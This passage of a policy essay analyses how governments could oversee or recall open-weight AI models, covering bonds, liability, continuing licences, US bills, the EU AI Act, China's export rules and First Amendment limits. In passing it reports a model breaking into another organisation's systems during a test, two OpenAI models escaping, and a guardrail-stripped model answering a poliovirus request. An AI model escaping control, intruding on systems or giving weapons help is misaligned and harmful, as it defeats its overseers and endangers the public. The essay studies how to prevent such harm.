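| Download site | Slows people who don't yet have a copy | Slows them more, because the files are harder to store and pass on |
| Cloud company | No effect | Stops copies that the company runs itself, and some on rented machines |
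| Business | Stops most open commercial use | Stops most open commercial use |
| Individual | Works only if the police find the computer | Rarely needed, since few individuals can run it |

The larger version of VibeVoice is a good example of a small model. AEmotion Studio's software compresses it to run in about 8 GB of memory on a gaming graphics card. A user needs a download site only once and doesn't need a cloud company at all, so Peng is mostly right about models like this. Small models can also do serious harm. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* points out that people make sexual images of children, and of adults who never consented, with models much smaller than those federal policy then focused on.

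MacCarthy's case is much stronger for a model that fills several racks of a data centre. A gang that can't rent American servers has to buy its own or find a foreign supplier, and both cost money and leave traces. But the well-funded groups that most worry Tse and colleagues are also the most able to find another supplier. A ban would mostly stop people who have the skill to misuse a large model but not the hardware to run it. This class of models may shrink as large models like Muse Spark Open become able to run on desktop computers.

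R Street's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting access controls a capability or only who can use it easily. Even the latter may be worth a lot if most of the harm comes from people who give up easily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 casual users and 100 skilled ones would misuse a model, and that a ban stops 80% of the casual users but only 10% of the skilled ones. The ban stops 73% of these people, but it prevents only 17% of the harm if the skilled users would have done 90% of it, compared with 73% if they would have done 10%. A ban therefore makes more sense against voice-cloning fraud, which needs little skill, than against a sophisticated attack on a power grid.

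MacCarthy concedes that foreign companies and data centres are the real obstacle. He proposes cooperation with China, which already works with American police against child-abuse networks and online scam centres. China might well agree to block a model that helps people make a virus. It seems much less likely to remove its own companies' most popular models from Chinese sites because American testers judged them too good at hacking.

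### Could liability or a bond replace revocation?

A regulator that can't recall a model could still make the developer pay for the harm it causes. Under a liability rule, victims sue the developer after the harm occurs. Under a bond, the developer deposits money before it publishes the weights and gets it back after some years if nothing serious has happened. Either arrangement might make a developer as careful as the threat of losing a licence would.

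In the earlier example, a release has an 80% chance of doing 50 units of good in total and a 20% chance of doing 300 units of harm. The developer earns 5 either way. If it had to pay for all the harm, its expected bill would be 60, so it wouldn't publish. That is the right result, because the release has an expected value of −20 to society.

Now suppose the developer owns only 20 units of assets. It can't lose more than that, so its expected bill falls to 4 and it publishes for an expected profit of 1. If the release turns out badly, the victims get 20 of the 300 units they lost, and they or the taxpayer bear the other 280. The developer is also bankrupt, so the regulator loses its remaining hold on it, and nobody may be left to issue warnings or publish a safer version.

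A bond of 300 would guarantee the money, but this developer couldn't post it without an insurer. An insurer that knew the odds would charge at least 60, and the project earns only 5. If the rules required such a bond, only rich companies could publish.

Full payment would also stop good releases, because developers of open-weight models give away most of the value they create. The more promising release, with a 90% chance of doing good, is worth 15 to society, but its developer would face an expected bill of 30 and wouldn't publish it either.

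A smaller bond works better. With a bond of 40, the developer of the riskier model expects to lose 8 and doesn't release it, while the developer of the safer model expects to lose 4 and does. Any bond between 25 and 50 deters the riskier release and allows the safer one. But the regulator would have to know what developers earn, and developers would have to judge their own models correctly. A developer that believed the riskier model had only a 5% chance of going wrong would expect to lose 2 and would release it. Guerreiro and colleagues found that taxes on harm fail for the same reason when developers are optimistic.

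Somebody also has to decide who caused the harm. In the hospital case, one person wrote the altered version, another posted it and a third used it. Tse and colleagues regard it as an open question who is responsible when people modify an open-weight model for harmful purposes. A bond could avoid some of this difficulty by listing the events that trigger payment, regardless of who is at fault. Developers would object, with some reason, to paying for other people's crimes, but they are the only ones in the chain who could have prevented all the copies.

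Even a perfect bond doesn't stop the model from doing harm. In the riskier example, a regulator that could revoke its permission after one period would limit the harm to 60 units. With a bond of 300, the victims are compensated, but the harm continues for all five periods and society still loses 300. No payment makes up for deaths. Liability and bonds can encourage some of the same caution before a release as the threat of revocation, but they can't prevent harm afterwards as revocation can. The NRC requires plant owners to have accident cover even though it can also shut a plant down.

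### Which powers still control the model

A regulator has continuing oversight of a model if it can inspect, change or stop the model while it runs. It keeps this oversight over copies that run on the servers of a company within its legal reach. A cloud company that sells access to an open-weight model could hold a continuing licence for that service, with inspections and the risk of suspension, even if it had no part in training the model. A hospital group that runs a copy for its own doctors could hold one too. Each licence would cover only one operator's copy, so suspending it would leave all the others running.

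After a model's weights are released, a regulator can still act on people and companies. It can fine the developer to influence what it does next, and order a download site to stop offering the weights. Liability rules and bonds affect who publishes models and who pays for any harm, while chip controls affect who can afford to run a large model. All of these measures can reduce harm, some by a lot, but none lets the regulator stop a copy that someone already has and can run at home.

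Encrypted weights may eventually let regulators do something close to a recall. Tse and colleagues describe early work on weights that would run only after an authorised decryption step, with the keys managed in the chip. A regulator could then order whoever controls the keys to withhold them. Nobody has shown that this works for the most capable models, and a single decrypted copy would defeat it.

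For now, the regulator in the hospital example could stop the copies on licensed services within hours and the copies in most businesses within weeks. But the security company found the dangerous copy somewhere else, and the regulator can stop it only if the police find the machine running it.

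## Where current laws and proposals place the decision

No regulator can stop every copy of a model once people have downloaded the weights, so a government that wants a say in the release has to act before publication. In early December 2026, neither American nor EU law required developers to get approval before publishing weights. The United States' pre-release review of powerful models is voluntary and reportedly excludes open-weight models. The European Commission can require a developer to recall a model after release. Several bills before Congress would let the government block a release, and China has proposed licences for some exports of AI technology.

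Four questions help compare these regimes: whether the developer needs approval before release, whether the rules cover open weights, what the authority can do after release, and whether the rules are in force.

### The American voluntary review

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up the American review and gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which officials help to choose.

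The tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was mediocre at breaking into computers would apparently escape review. The 30-day period also comes early. A developer might launch the model publicly months after its partners get it, and publish the weights later still, but the order does not provide for another review at either step.

The Washington Times (2026) reported that an earlier draft of the order would have invited companies to share their models for 90 days before public launch. Companies reportedly feared this would delay their products or stop them from sharing models with allied countries that run their own tests. Press accounts attributed the opposition to Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, while OpenAI reportedly supported the order.

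The order also states that its section on AI models doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing them. Officials therefore can't read the order as authority to make developers get approval before publishing weights, but the clause doesn't limit other laws. Congress could still pass such a rule, and the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 under export law ten days after the order.

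Companies therefore have reason to treat the review as compulsory. MacCarthy calls it voluntary in name only, because a developer that refuses to cooperate risks export controls or some other intervention. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, even calls it a de facto licensing system. In mid-October the government still hadn't published the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or whether a company in the scheme could share its model with a foreign government. Export controls are a much weaker threat to a developer of open weights, because the controls generally stop applying once the weights are public.

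### The exemption for open weights

Open-weight models from American companies are reportedly exempt from the review (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). MacCarthy thinks the exemption covers Chinese open-weight models too. The June order doesn't mention open weights, so the exemption must come from the unpublished framework that agencies finished in August.

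As a result, the government reviews only the models that it could still stop after release. If it had to exempt one group, exempting these models would risk less harm, because it could still stop one that turned out to be dangerous.

MacCarthy traces the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. Some officials had suggested export controls on Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged copying of American models through distillation. The campaigners answered that open models help small companies compete and adapt AI to their own needs. Truth on the Market makes the related argument that a healthy mix of open and hosted models lets defensive tools spread widely. It also argues that if an open model can nearly catch up with the leaders within a few quarters, parts of the market are becoming a commodity business.

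These are good reasons not to ban open models, which MacCarthy agrees would be a terrible idea, but much weaker reasons not to test them. Z.ai voluntarily held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for three weeks, so a review of up to 30 days can't be an impossible burden. The order limits the review to models above the NSA's threshold, so the exemption affects only the open-weight models with the strongest hacking skills.

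Reviewers of an open model should ignore its removable safeguards and test an altered copy, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This answers another common argument, that testing open models is pointless because anyone can remove their safeguards. It is a better answer than MacCarthy's, which is that people can also get around a hosted model's safeguards by distilling or fine-tuning the model. MacCarthy's reply isn't very convincing, because the developer of a hosted model can watch for both and cut off the customer.

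MacCarthy also describes an experiment by Andrew Yoon, research director of the nonprofit CivAI. Yoon asked an altered Chinese open-weight model without guardrails how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and the model answered. The experiment shows that the model would answer such a request, but not whether the answer was correct or would help a beginner more than a textbook would. A government review could determine both.

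Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another organisation's systems during a test, and MacCarthy's best point is that it makes no sense to excuse version 1.2 from the same scrutiny just because Meta planned to publish its weights. The exemption also rewards publication, since a developer that finds the review burdensome can avoid it by giving up control of the model. MacCarthy thinks it also gives up leverage over China, which would have more reason to cooperate on AI risks if reviews were a condition of market access.

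### The bills before Congress

Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for mandatory vetting, partly because the current approach is unpredictable. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had abilities similar to Fable 5's, but the government treated the two very differently, and it never explained what made Fable 5 safe enough to return. A statute could at least set one standard for everyone.

Members of Congress had put forward three major AI bills by early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues report no exemption for open weights in any of the bills.

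The MONITOR Act comes closest to a one-time release permission. Senator Adam Schiff announced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect make the administration's current practice official. But if it applied equally to open weights, it would be a large change from that practice.

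The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft, and the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text.

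Evaluators already inside the company could learn about a model long before anyone applies to publish it, which would help because publication is irreversible. But most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months. If open-weight models continue to trail hosted ones by about half a year, they will by then match hosted models a year newer than today's. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but after publication the Secretary could use them only against copies controlled by someone the Secretary can reach.

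The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This rule fits an AI agent that accesses a stranger's network without anyone intending it, but it fits a criminal's use of a downloaded copy less well, because the criminal intends the attack.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan led the first version, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), deals directly with weights. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which plainly includes offering it for download. It also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change large enough to require a new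 assessment of catastrophic risk.

A developer that had already launched a hosted model would therefore have to assess it again before publishing the weights. This is the right place for a separate check. In the July version, however, the developer makes and discloses the assessment, and no official has to approve the release.

Under the text, a model's risks are acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. That standard doesn't account for what the regulator could learn by waiting or whether it could stop the model later, so it can be too lenient for published weights and too strict for a hosted model.

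The definition of catastrophic risk is more careful. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Developers needn't count information that people could get in similar form from a source other than an AI model. A company therefore couldn't excuse its model's answers by showing that a rival's open-weight model gives similar ones, which makes it harder for a series of small increases in risk to add up to a dangerous one. However, help with a weapon counts only if it isn't "publicly available", and a court might decide that help from a downloadable model is, which could create a loophole.

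The July text would also miss some developers. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verifier. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Revenue is a poor guide to the danger of a model that the developer gives away. A developer that had spent $2 billion and earned $40 million would face none of these duties, even if millions of people had downloaded its model.

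The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The regulator could raise that threshold but not lower it, so as training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could be trained with too few calculations to be covered.

The July text would create something like a continuing licence for verifiers, but not for models. The regulator would have to revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete, it lost its independence, or models it had passed turned out to be unsafe through its own fault. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a verifier could see a company's unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then consider an emergency order. That is quick enough for many problems with a hosted model, but an order that arrived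 three days after a model's weights were published would already be late.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), developers of the most advanced systems would have to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The Homeland Security Department could order them to use it. No developer can keep that ability over published weights, so a strict reading of the bill would forbid the publication of any model it covers. Congress ought to clarify whether it intends that or means the bill to apply only to the developer's own copies.

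An older bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* (October 2025), is clearer on this point. A developer that hadn't complied with an Energy Department testing programme couldn't deploy a covered model, and the ban expressly included open-source release. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. A daily fine works well against a hosted model, since the company can stop the violation by switching the model off. It is harder to say when the violation ends if the company has deleted its files but thousands of other people still have copies.

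Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a Senate draft that would let the government block models and impose a duty of care on AI companies, but would override state laws. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which would let the government block a launch at the same levels of harm as the FRONTIER Act (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion), according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that Anthropic's draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Anthropic has an obvious interest in narrower powers after what happened to Fable 5. But almost any law with clear criteria would restrain a government that now acts without them, so Hashim's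 comparison with today isn't decisive by itself.

For now, the American laws that Congress might build on are state laws. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law took effect in January 2026. Like the FRONTIER Act, it defines deployment broadly enough to include a download, but it doesn't require the state to approve deployment. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a dramatic political shift away from such rules afterwards. The bills of late 2026 suggest a shift back.

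### The EU's power to require a recall

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, lets a developer release a general-purpose model without prior approval. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

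The EU AI Act exempts developers of open-weight models from writing certain technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The exemption doesn't cover models classed as posing systemic risk, so the Act treats the most powerful open-weight and hosted models much alike.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act gives the Commission its strongest power. Where "necessary and appropriate", it can request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The request is effectively binding, because a developer that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

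For a hosted model, this is close to the power to suspend a continuing licence. For published weights, much depends on what "recall" means. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as any measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use, which suggests a duty to try. A developer could delete its own page, ask hosting sites to remove their copies and tell known users to stop. If this counts as compliance, the recall would leave most other copies running. The definition is also written for complete AI systems, and the Act doesn't specify how it applies to weights alone.

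Withdrawal is more realistic, because it is meant only to stop further supply. But the Commission would struggle to reach the people who alter models. Its 2025 guidelines set a rough rule that someone who modifies a model counts as a new provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than that.

Like a liability rule, the recall power may therefore affect developers' decisions mainly before release. A developer that knows it can't carry out a recall, and that it could face a large fine as a result, has a reason to test more carefully or to keep the model hosted.

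The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use a hosted model through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

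Under China's proposed export rules, developers would need a licence to export listed technologies as open source, but the procedure would be simplified. Technology already made public through an open-source release or a paper would be exempt. As under the American export rules, the government's authority would end once the weights are public. Developers would have some reason to publish before the final list takes effect, although they must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

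China's proposal formally includes a decision before publication, which the American review does not. But an export licence is designed to control who gets a country's technology. An official could grant one for a dangerous model because it was commercially unimportant, or refuse one for a harmless model because it was valuable. Open-source exports, the only ones nobody can reverse, may also get a lighter check under the simplified procedure.

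### Would a permit to publish be constitutional?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech. American courts are particularly hostile to "prior restraints", which are orders or permit rules that stop people from publishing something. Courts prefer to let people publish and then punish those who break a valid law, because a court can then examine what they published. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War.

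That preference suits books and newspapers, but with model weights it directs the government to act after publication, when it can do the least about them. So it matters a great deal whether weights count as speech.

*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) bases its case on two established rights. Americans have a right to receive information from any source, and companies have a right to editorial control, which AI developers exercise when they choose training data, set a model's objectives and design its guardrails. The argument concerns a model's outputs and is weaker when applied to its weights. If a regulator refuses to let a developer publish the weights but allows it to host the model, the public can still receive the outputs and the developer keeps its editorial control. A developer could answer that the weights contain its choices, much as an anthology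 contains its editor's.

An essay in Lawfare, a journal on law and national security, argues that language models themselves have a claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, though it concedes that this claim is contestable. If they are pure speech, the government could restrict them only for a compelling reason and by narrow means.

On the other side, Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights work mainly as instructions for a machine, whereas programmers use source code to express ideas to each other. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that even a model's outputs are hardly messages from one person to another, since ChatGPT may name Paul as the best Beatle when nobody at OpenAI agrees. It still accepts that weights may have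 some First Amendment protection. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and suggests that licensing could borrow from existing schemes for aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants.

Rozenshtein's comparison seems right for most people who download a model, since they want to run it and never look at the weights. It is weaker for researchers, who study weights to learn how models work and share them for that purpose. A federal appeals court dealt with a similar mix of expression and function in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). It treated a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs as speech, but upheld a ban on distributing it because the ban targeted what the program did. A court that took this approach to weights would leave considerable room to regulate them.

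The regulator's reasons for refusing a release would then matter. If it refuses because the model can break into a bank, it is objecting to something the model does, but refusing because the model explains how to grow a pathogen looks more like censoring information. The July FRONTIER text covers both kinds of danger, so a court might uphold one part of it and not the other.

In 1979 an American federal judge weighed the two possible mistakes before stopping *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would violate important rights, but that wrongly letting it publish might help to bring about a nuclear war, which would make those rights worthless. The government dropped the case within months because others had published similar information. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests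 that a judge might accept irreversibility as a reason for restraint. The case also shows how quickly a restraint becomes useless once an equivalent appears elsewhere.

*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a film censorship law, is the standard model for the kind of protections Vagle wants in a licensing scheme. Under that decision, a censor must grant the permit or go to court within a short, fixed time. The censor has to prove that the refusal is justified, and the court has to decide promptly. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that permit rules unrelated to what people say don't need all of these protections, but do need clear standards that a court can apply. A scheme run like the suspension of Fable 5, with no published criteria and no appeal, would probably fail under either case.

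These safeguards conflict with the testing needed for an irreversible decision, because worst-case testing takes weeks and *Freedman* allows only a brief delay. A regulator could reduce this conflict by testing the model while the developer hosts it, leaving little work to do when the developer applies to publish.

The burden of proof is a harder problem. A cautious approach would require proof that an irreversible release is safe, but *Freedman* requires the government to show that a refusal is justified. Congress could narrow this gap by defining the danger as a level of risk. The government would then have to prove, for instance, that a release had at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is much easier than proving that it would cause one. People could dispute the number, but a court could at least review it.

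### The regimes compared

These were the main regimes on 5 December 2026. The entries for the FRONTIER Act describe the July text.

| Regime | Approval needed before release? | Covers open weights? | Powers after release | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order and August framework | No, the review is voluntary | Reportedly not | None of its own, though officials have used export law against hosted models | Yes |
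| California's law | No | Yes | Incident reports and penalties | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Yes | No exemption reported | Power to block dangerous models | No, a bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government tests first, and the Commerce Secretary can block release | No exemption reported | Emergency orders, civil penalties and liability | No, a discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | No, but publishing weights calls for a new risk assessment | Yes, if the developer is large enough | Emergency orders | No, a bill since revised |
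| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Unclear, since no developer can shut down published weights | Orders to slow, suspend or shut down a model | No, a bill |
| EU AI Act | No | Yes, with fewer documents required below the systemic-risk level | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines | Yes, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| China's draft export controls | Yes for listed technologies, with simpler licensing for open-source exports | Yes, unless already public | None over technology that is already public | No, but exporters must register in advance |
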